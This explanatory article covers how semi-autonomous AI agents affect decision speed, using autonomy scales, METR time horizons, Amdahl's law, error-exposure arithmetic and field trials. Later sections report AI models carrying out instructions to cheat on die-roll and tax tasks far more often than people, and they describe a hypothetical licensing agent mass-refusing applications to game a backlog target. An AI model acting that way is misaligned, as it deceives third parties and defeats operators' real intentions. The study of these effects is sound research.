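# Semi-autonomous agents and the speed of decisions in government, business and public life

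## What semi-autonomous agents are and what counts as a faster decision

A semi-autonomous agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps and needs a person's input at only some of them. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and computer code, connected to tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Public offices, companies and private citizens give agents work that people used to hand to one another, such as reading documents, checking records, comparing offers and writing letters. An agent can go from one step to the next without waiting for a person to resume the work, so it can cut the time between a question and an action. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets its goal and on whose behalf it acts.

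Agents work in a loop. The agent receives a goal, breaks it into a plan and calls a tool to carry out the first step. The tool might return a page of search results, an error message or a row from a register. The agent uses that output to choose the next step, and continues until it reaches the goal, fails or has to ask a person. A simple chatbot stops after one answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Because an agent builds each step on earlier results, a mistake at step three can still affect step thirty.

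*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small demonstration of this by the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 the company had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude identified a demand for speciality drinks, found products and adjusted the stock. But it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, and the loss had built up through many actions, most of them trivial.

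The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* (2026), on the OECD paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), separates two terms that people often use interchangeably. An "AI agent" perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools to achieve specific goals, and adapts as inputs and circumstances change. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide a task among themselves and pursue a complex objective over an extended period with minimal supervision. A semi-autonomous agent can be either a single model with a few tools or a team of them, and both change the person's job. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) contrasts earlier generative tools, which mainly respond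 to a prompt, with agentic systems, which plan the steps themselves while a person sets only the goal and the boundaries.

### Degrees of autonomy

"A degree of autonomy" is vague, so engineers have long used graded scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels the car industry uses for automated driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels for agents built on language models and names each after the role left to the user.

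| Level | User's role | What the agent does | When the user comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on command | At every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works jointly with the user | Whenever the user wants to edit the work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work | When the agent needs the user's expertise or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone on most steps | At a failure, a high-risk state or an action that needs approval |
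| 5 | Observer | Plans and carries out everything | Only to read the activity logs or press the emergency off switch |

(The scale's "operator" is a user who directs every move. Elsewhere the word has the wider meaning given above: whoever sets the agent's goal, at any level.)

Semi-autonomous agents are at levels two to four of this scale. Most of the interesting questions about speed arise at levels three and four, where the agent leads and the person responds. A chatbot that only answers questions is at the bottom of the scale or just below it, since it takes no actions for anyone to direct, and a system that never asks for human input is at level five.

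The scale grades the user's role, not the agent's skill, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet Feng and colleagues had already placed two research systems at level five: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes them up. A system qualifies for that level if its user can only watch it or switch it off, even if it is not especially capable. The same model can therefore run at level two in one office and level four in another, depending on the permissions each operator gave it.

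### A licence application, step by step

For example, a café owner might apply to the city for a licence to put tables on the pavement. The city's licensing office runs an agent, so the office is the operator, and the agent's goal is to bring each application to a lawful outcome. The work follows a decision cycle of gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting and checking the result.

The agent first reads the form, looks the café up in the business register and fetches the street plan. It finds that the insurance certificate has expired and writes to the owner for a new one. It then analyses the application, comparing the drawing with the rule on how much pavement must stay clear and sorting through two objections from neighbours. The choice is between granting the licence, refusing it, and granting it on condition that the tables come in by ten at night. To act on that choice,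 someone or something has to enter the licence in the register and send it to the owner. Checking comes last and can take months. An inspector may measure the pavement, a neighbour may complain, or somebody may notice that the street plan was out of date.

At level three the agent would do most of this and stop to ask an officer how much weight to give the neighbours' objections. At level four it would work without stopping and refer only the files that meet conditions the office had set beforehand, perhaps every refusal and every case where the clear width is within a few centimetres of the limit. At level five it would issue all the licences, and the officers would read the log.

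Drawing on research in public administration, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that discretionary decision-making takes up only a small fraction of a public servant's time, next to administration and co-ordination. Official tasks also depend on one another, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. They add that studies of past failures, among them the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims, often blame too much emphasis on the deciding step and too little on the steps before and after it. An agent that speeds up only the choice between "grant" and "refuse" therefore saves little time overall.

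### Two meanings of "faster"

Latency is the time one decision takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of decisions completed in a given time. People use "faster" for both, but either can improve without the other.

Suppose the café's application takes thirty working days, but an officer works on the file for only two hours. The rest is spent waiting for the new insurance certificate and for the end of the period in which neighbours may object. If an agent prepares the file and cuts the officer's part to ten minutes, the café owner gets a decision less than two hours sooner and will not notice. But an officer with six hours a day for such files can now close thirty-six instead of three, so throughput rises twelvefold while latency hardly changes.

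Waits can also get shorter while the number of files closed each day stays the same. If officers used to open a new file only on the tenth day, and the agent now spots the expired certificate within a minute of receipt, some owners get their licences almost ten days sooner, even though the officers still close three files a day.

The two do interact when the waiting is a queue. If applications sit for weeks because the officer has a backlog, then higher throughput eats the backlog and latency falls with it. Little's law, a standard result of queueing theory, states the relation for an office in a steady state:

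files open at once = throughput × latency

If the office completes three applications a day and each takes thirty days, it has 90 files open. If it completes thirty-six a day, each still takes thirty days, and enough people apply to keep it busy, it has 1,080 open. A claim that agents make an organisation "ten times faster" means little unless we know which quantity grew or shrank by a factor of ten, and where the waiting was.

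The speed of a decision also depends on which event counts as its end. In the definition that Gardhouse and colleagues examine, the European Union's AI Act lists "recommendations" and "decisions" as separate kinds of AI output. The licensing agent's draft ("grant, tables in by ten") is a recommendation. It changes nothing for the café until an officer signs it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. If the agent has permission to write to the register while an officer watches and can step in (a human on the loop), the same draft becomes a decision that takes effect, and the owner can put the tables out. If an office receives recommendations in five minutes but signs them only on Fridays, its decisions can come a week after the recommendations.

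The boundary is less clear than the two words suggest. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even an agent that only compiles evidence makes small discretionary choices about what to include and how to present it, so it has made part of the decision before the officer starts reading. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals", in which a person may sign without exercising judgement, among the open problems of level four. Some actions also take effect partway through the cycle. When the agent wrote to the café owner for a new certificate, nobody had decided anything about the licence, but the owner already had a request from the city to deal with.

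### What agents could do in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of how much work an agent can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of the results, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable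 Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting. On the original plot the horizon doubled every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

It is easy to read this as a measure of speed, or of how long an agent can run unattended. It is neither, as the method makes clear. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve passes through one half. Written out, with *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *b* for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer:

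chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The formula does not include the agent's running time. A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, whether the model takes twenty minutes or two days. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, mostly because the agents take fewer actions. It gives no exact running times because these vary greatly with the set-up and with who hosts the model.

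A longer time horizon means that an agent can complete a longer chain of dependent steps within a single case, as in work where each fix reveals a new problem. It doesn't mean that the agent can handle more cases at once. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because an operator could split them among a thousand copies of the model. The same reasoning applies to a pile of café applications.

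An agent that succeeds half the time overall may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running an agent again after it fails will often produce the same failure.

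Outside analyses support the trend in METR's time horizons but show that any single figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much easier tenfold jump than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

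The type of task is a bigger reason for caution for anyone thinking about licensing offices. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and those in the standard suite are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the material, who are closer to a new hire than to an officer with ten years' experience. Agents do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models are improving at such design tasks too, and newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong, at the research group Epoch AI, tried six leading models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable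 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee. The evidence for government work is even thinner. Rystrøm and colleagues screened more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks, looking for a benchmark that tested realistic public-sector processes from end to end and also reported cost and fairness, and no single benchmark met all their criteria.

Direct measurements of speed are rarer than measurements of horizons. One pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone the same job, to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because these are hours of active human work rather than elapsed time, they are better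 evidence of how much one person can get through than of how soon any one answer arrives. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

### Wiener's warning

The worry that machines might act too fast for the people in charge of them is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a 1959 lecture. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed an assumption of the time that people can always step in and change a machine's course because they put everything into it. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished by then, so human criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This argument requires only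 that the machine be faster than its makers, not more intelligent. He compared the problem to a driver whose senses and reflexes are so slow that the car hits a wall before he brakes.

Wiener distinguished between being able to stop a machine and knowing when to stop it. An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared lacking that knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand.

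Automated trading, in which programs buy and sell before a person could read the price, resembles the car. But another of Wiener's examples fits most offices better. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The bottles pile up before he finds out they won't sell, even though nothing in the factory happens at superhuman speed. The licensing office could have the same problem. If its agent misreads the rule on clear pavement and the first complaint takes 20 working days to arrive, the office will have up to 60 licences to re-examine if it issues three a day, and up to 720 if it issues 36 a day.

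Wiener shows that correcting a machine while it runs may come too late, but his argument doesn't cover what people can do before it starts. In the factory example, a limit on unsold stock, programmed before production began, would have saved the owner without anyone having to understand the machine in time.

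## How agents shorten a decision, and which steps stay slow

An agent can save time because it reads faster than a person, can run in many copies, goes straight from one of its own steps on a file to the next, works nights and weekends, and can detect that a decision is due before anyone asks for one. Each advantage depends on conditions that many offices do not meet, and none shortens a waiting period required by law.

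### The sources of speed

*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that ran studies with human participants, from the first idea to the manuscript. For each study, the agents went through roughly 1,000 to 3,000 publications and ran for about 17 hours, not counting data collection. People typically need weeks to months for comparable work. The agents still had to wait for participants to answer before they could analyse the data.

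An agent can read this quickly only when it can open the documents. If the street plan is a paper map in a cabinet, or another authority keeps the land register closed to outside software, the agent has to write to someone and wait, just as an officer would. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) lists unavailable data and poorly matched systems among the technology's limits. It is worse if the agent doesn't notice that a document is missing and carries on without it.

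Running copies of an agent in parallel mainly increases the number of files processed in a given time, as long as the budget and the connected systems can support them. It does less to speed up a single file. Separate agents could check the café's insurance, register entry and pavement width at the same time, but the draft decision has to wait for all three checks.

Splitting work among agents can also lower its quality when the steps depend on one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central co-ordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams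 whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work before combining it. These figures measure quality rather than time, but an office that has to redo a bad result loses the time it saved by splitting the work.

Files spend much of their time waiting between steps. *Why am I Waiting?* (2022), which presents a method for finding delays in an organisation's event logs, distinguishes five causes: people collect cases to handle in a batch, they are busy with earlier cases, they take other cases first, they are off duty, or something outside the process holds the case up. An agent that carries a file through several steps can remove most of the waiting caused by batches, busy colleagues and absences between those steps. It needs permission to use the systems on both sides of each handover. It can't do much about outside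 causes, such as an applicant who is slow to reply, and the other delays return when the file goes back to a person, such as someone who signs files only on Fridays.

Agents that work around the clock help most when a case arrives outside office hours. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment firm that let an AI voice agent conduct job interviews at any hour. Among people the firm hired remotely, the average time from application to interview was 0.56 days with the AI and 1.93 days with a human recruiter. The medians were much closer, at 0.32 and 0.51 days, so most of the average saving came from a minority of long waits. When an agent needs an officer's answer outside office hours, the case still waits until the officer starts work.

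Continuous monitoring can shorten the time before a decision cycle begins. An agent that checks every night for lapsed insurance can open a review of the café's licence the next morning. An office without such an agent might not learn of the lapse until somebody was hurt. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats monitoring after a decision as part of the same chain as gathering information, since a firm uses what it sees after one trade to decide the next.

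Monitoring works only if the warning sign appears in the data early enough. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent that handled standard customer-service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A monitoring program followed each chat and called in a worker when it detected a risk of failure. Its alarms about frustrated customers tended to come late in the chat. Chats with these alarms took 40.8% longer than comparable chats that a person handled throughout, and customers rated them 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale.

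All five sources work best when the agent runs for many steps without a person, but errors can build up over long runs. Liang (2026) calculates this effect in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance (0.99^100) of completing a hundred steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person would have to check after every 22 steps at 99% accuracy, or every 223 steps at 99.9%, and each check can reintroduce a delay. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects its own. Real agents catch some mistakes, and METR's results for GPT-5 show failures clustering on particular tasks, so the percentages illustrate how errors compound but don't predict how often a given agent will fail.

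### Amdahl's law and a hundred-day permit

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster. With *p* for the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and *s* for how many times faster that part becomes, the overall speed-up *S* is:

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a permit takes 100 days: 40 for analysis and drafting, and 60 for public notice, replies from other bodies and sign-off. If an agent makes the analysis and drafting 20 times faster, those 40 days become two and the permit takes 62 days, a speed-up of *S* = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/20) = 1.61. If the agent did its part instantly, the permit would still take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67, which is the most any agent can achieve unless the other steps also get faster.

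| Change to the process | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 |
| Analysis and drafting 20 times faster | 62 | 1.61 |
| Analysis and drafting instant | 60 | 1.67 |
| 20 times faster, but officers spend six more days checking the drafts | 68 | 1.47 |
| No agent, and the other 60 days halved | 70 | 1.43 |
| 20 times faster, and the other 60 days halved | 32 | 3.13 |

Once the agent is in place, a better agent can save at most two more days. Halving the remaining 60 days would save 30, but that requires changing the law, adding staff or consulting neighbours differently. Liang makes the same point about clinical trials, laboratory experiments and regulatory approval, which take time however quickly anyone thinks.

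The value of *p* varies widely between offices. *The Work Before the Work* describes simple environmental clearances at Idaho National Laboratory, where the determination was uncomplicated and writing the project description took the most time. A drafting agent can save far more time there than in an office where files mostly sit in a notice period.

Checking the agent's output is a step that did not exist before, and it can use up much of the gain. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time for a sequence in which a model writes a draft, an expert reviews it, and the expert does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked through the numbers for GPT-5. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average task, GPT-5 needs about 4.5, and the review takes 109. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's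 in 39% of cases. If the expert redoes everything else from scratch:

speed-up = 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

If flawed drafts take no time to fix, the speedup is 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56. OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, which counts only the time the model runs. Models have improved since GPT-5, and better drafts move the speedup towards 3.56. But even a perfect model that answered instantly would give a speedup of only about 3.7 in this workflow unless the review became quicker.

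Adding agents has a similar limit. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) replaces *s* in Amdahl's formula with the number of agents multiplied by an efficiency below one, because agents that co-ordinate in ordinary language misunderstand one another and duplicate work. If 80% of a job can be split up and the efficiency is 0.8, five agents give a speed-up of 2.5, and the speed-up can't exceed 5 however many agents are added. In the paper's code-review example, where each extra agent also adds overhead, adding agents stops helping at about five.

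### Measured gains in whole processes

Few studies follow a case beyond the step that became faster. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) did so in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The software was an image classifier, not an agent, but the trial tested the same idea, that a fast first step would speed up everything after it. One such classifier, qXR, can assess an X-ray within 30 seconds of its capture, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*.

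On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the software. Time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues think the likely reason is that hospitals had too little capacity to report images immediately and arrange follow-up scans. Members of the same team had earlier tried having radiographers read the X-ray at once and send patients directly for a same-day CT. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without any AI.

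In the recruitment experiment, a later step took more than twice as long, although Amdahl's law assumes that untouched steps keep their old length. The firm took 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines and randomly gave applicants a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice. A human recruiter made every hiring decision. Among the remote hires, the AI interviews came sooner, as described above, but the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days, against 2.58 after a human interview. Jabarian and Henkel had expected something like this, since a recruiter who did not conduct an interview has to review it afterwards. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without. That difference could still be chance (p = 0.06), but there is no sign that the AI made the whole process faster.

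The Taobao study did find a small gain in the complete service chat. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise the agent on standard questions while answering the rest. The experiment covered 680,676 chats. When the agent finished without help, chats were 64.6% shorter than comparable human ones. It did so in only 35% of the chats it handled, and the ones it passed to a person usually took longer than if a person had started them. Across all chats on standard questions, the saving was 16.8%. Those chats made up 5.8% of the total, so across the workers' whole load the average chat became 3.2% shorter. The overall saving was so much smaller than 64.6% largely because the agent could take on only a small share of the work. Agents have improved since 2024 and would probably finish more chats alone today.

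A process can also look shorter because someone else is doing the work. *Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments with structured AI interviews. It estimates that recruiters' workload in a standard screening round fell from about 160 hours to 82, because more of the candidates who reached them were good enough to pass. But roughly 6,400 applicants spent about 40 minutes each on the interview, or about 4,170 hours in total, while applicants in the comparison group spent a few minutes uploading a CV.

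### Single tasks and unverified claims

Time saved on single tasks is easier to measure, but it is a poor predictor of when a decision arrives. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and OpenAI tested coding agents on drafting sections of US environmental reviews. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work*, nineteen experts looked at tasks drawn from the documents of 18 federal agencies and judged that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or about 15% of drafting time. OpenAI notes that the tasks were well specified and came with the relevant context, unlike real permitting decisions, and PNNL (2026) adds that the systems still need human oversight. Even if all 40 days of analysis and drafting in the permit example were drafting, a 15% saving would reduce the total from 100 days to 94.

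Results for single tasks also change quickly and depend on how the average is calculated. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15%. But in a METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo reanalysed the trial's 246 tasks and found that the same data also support a figure of 24% for the increase in total hours. By late 2025, returning developers in METR's follow-up were about 18% faster with AI, though there were only nine of them.

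The most striking numbers come from vendors and officials:

- Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, write for Google DeepMind that its PlanAssist tool reduces assessment times for householder planning applications in the UK by up to 58%. That is a maximum, and it covers the assessment stage.
- A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission official credits AI with taking months off licensing reviews, according to Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.
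- An official at the US agency that runs security clearances says that AI can cut parts of the vetting from months to hours, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. The claim covers parts of the process and not the clearance as a whole.
- The US State Department estimates that its chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. That is staff time, which may or may not bring any decision forward.

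Municipalities that use eCheck, a program that compares building plans with local codes before a human reviewer opens the file, report 55% shorter review cycles and 81% fewer resubmissions, according to *The Work Before the Work*. Each rejected plan goes back to the applicant and then through the queue again, so catching the fault at the start removes a round of waiting. If these figures hold up, an agent can shorten the slow part of the process without making any single step faster.

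### Whether speed improves the decision

Advocates of agents often add that faster decisions will also be better, because agents consider more information and give people time for difficult cases. The Taobao experiment partly supports this. Workers who handed standard questions to the agent switched away from their remaining chats less often, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. But ratings for the standard questions fell by 0.41 points, even though customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

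In the recruitment experiment, hiring decisions improved but were no faster overall. Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to start and stay at least a month. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main estimates are based on 53,660 applications assigned directly to one kind of interviewer. In the 2026 version of their paper on the experiment, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information. If so, the firm might have benefited about as much from an AI interviewer available only during office hours.

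Other work became faster but less accurate. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, they took about 25% less time and produced better work. On a task chosen to be just beyond those abilities, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the AI saved time overall on that task only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in under about 48 minutes.

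A stronger model doesn't automatically solve this, because people tend to check good tools less. Lijo models a person who weighs the time spent checking against the time needed to deal with a missed error. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if it slips through. This person should keep checking until the chance of a missed error falls to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, whether the draft started with a 5% or a 20% chance of being wrong. A better model therefore shortens the checking but doesn't lower the final error rate until the model itself errs less than 0.85% of the time. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors. A more general prediction is that someone who trusts the tool too much will be faster and let more errors through.

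Lijo tested that prediction on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The test involved one model and 40 drafts per condition, and it doesn't show how people would behave.

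Speed improves a decision when delay does damage, as with a growing tumour, or when speed lets people try more options. According to Will, an official at the US National Institutes of Health said at a conference in October 2026 that AI had helped the agency reach the point of failure in days instead of months. Failing early is useful in research, where a team can drop the idea and try another, but not when a benefits office wrongly stops a payment.

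### Exposure: how errors accumulate

The number of wrong actions an operator takes before stopping an error is its exposure:

exposure = rate of action × share wrong × time to detect and stop

Suppose a faulty rule causes an error in every case, and nobody notices for five days. A team that decides 600 cases a day makes 3,000 errors in that time. An agent that decides 50,000 a day, working around the clock, makes 3,000 errors in 86 minutes and 250,000 in five days.

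A much more accurate agent can do almost as much damage as the team. If only 1% of its decisions are wrong and the fault lasts five days, the exposure is 50,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 2,500 wrong decisions. The operator can reduce this by slowing the agent, making it more accurate or finding the fault sooner. Agents do little to speed up detection when it depends on complaints, because people still take as long to open a wrong letter, understand it and object.

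Rare faults are also slow to find by inspection. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has to examine about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. The agent makes 300 decisions in under nine minutes, but checking them at ten minutes a file would take one reviewer 50 hours. Ten reviewers could finish in five hours, during which the agent would make about 10,000 more decisions, about 100 of them wrong.

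## How agents carry out and enlarge their operators' intentions

An agent that repeats a faulty rule 50,000 times a day would repeat a deliberate instruction just as often. Suppose the head of the café owner's licensing office types, "Get the backlog below 200 files by the end of the month." The agent has to turn this one line into thousands of steps, most of which the line doesn't specify. When an insurance certificate has expired, the agent could write to the owner for a new one or refuse the application at once. Refusing is quicker, and a refused file no longer counts towards the backlog, so the agent might send out several hundred refusals that nobody at the office intended.

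A team of officers would have to fill the same gaps. Some would ask the head what she meant, some would keep writing to owners out of habit, and one might object that the office can't lawfully refuse people without giving them a chance to send a certificate. These officers slow the work down, but they also check it. Using an agent removes both the delay and the check, unless somebody has designed it to ask questions or refuse instructions.

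### Cheating through a machine

People cheat less than they could, partly because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments in four studies to test whether that restraint weakens when a machine does the cheating. More than 8,000 people took part, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

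The first two studies used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a reported two and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. People in a control group did their own reporting. Three other groups could hand the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

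| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported the ten rolls | 95% |
| By rules | Set the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| By examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

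In the first study, with 597 people, everyone in the three program groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, participants in those groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a person has to spell out. To cheat by writing rules, a participant must write that a one becomes a six. With the dial, the participant only asks for profit, and the program works out which numbers to change.

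The honesty figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time, about the rate in the experiment. But they would also have picked the full-profit end only 14% of the time, and between a third and a half of participants chose it. The main findings also held when the team analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

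In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model, and another 975 people acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, so people may behave differently when they type instructions than when they turn a dial. The study found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human agent.

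The agents themselves differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and human agents in 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, although the humans could earn a bonus for complying. In a further run on 55 instructions of this kind, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%.

The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared sum to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines, intending machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the instructions to declare nothing, and human agents carried out 26%.

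A breakdown in the working-paper version by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) makes the human agents look less principled. Among agents told to declare no income, 35% of the people declared all of it, as did GPT-4 in 35% of cases. People fully obeyed the order less often than GPT-4 because another 39% of them declared part of the income, which GPT-4 seldom did. In this task, people partly obeyed a dishonest order slightly more often than they refused it.

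The team also tried to stop the cheating by adding one of three reminders. One was a general appeal to fairness and integrity, one described inaccurate reporting as dishonest, and one flatly prohibited misreporting. The team put each reminder either in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating on the die rolls with any of the six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition was at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the models complied less often to begin with, and more of the reminders worked. A company can add a prohibition to every instruction its staff type, but it is unlikely to do so if it wants the cheating.

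More delegation can mean more dishonesty even if people's intentions stay the same:

dishonest acts = tasks delegated × share of orders that are dishonest × share of those that agents carry out

Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 in the die-roll task raises the last term from 42% to 93%, which multiplies the dishonest acts by 2.2. If delegation also becomes so easy that people delegate ten times as many tasks, the factor is 22. Köbis and colleagues note, however, that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Their tasks also involved small sums and strangers, and an employee who won't cheat to earn a stranger a few cents might still cheat for an employer who can fire them.

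### How newer models respond

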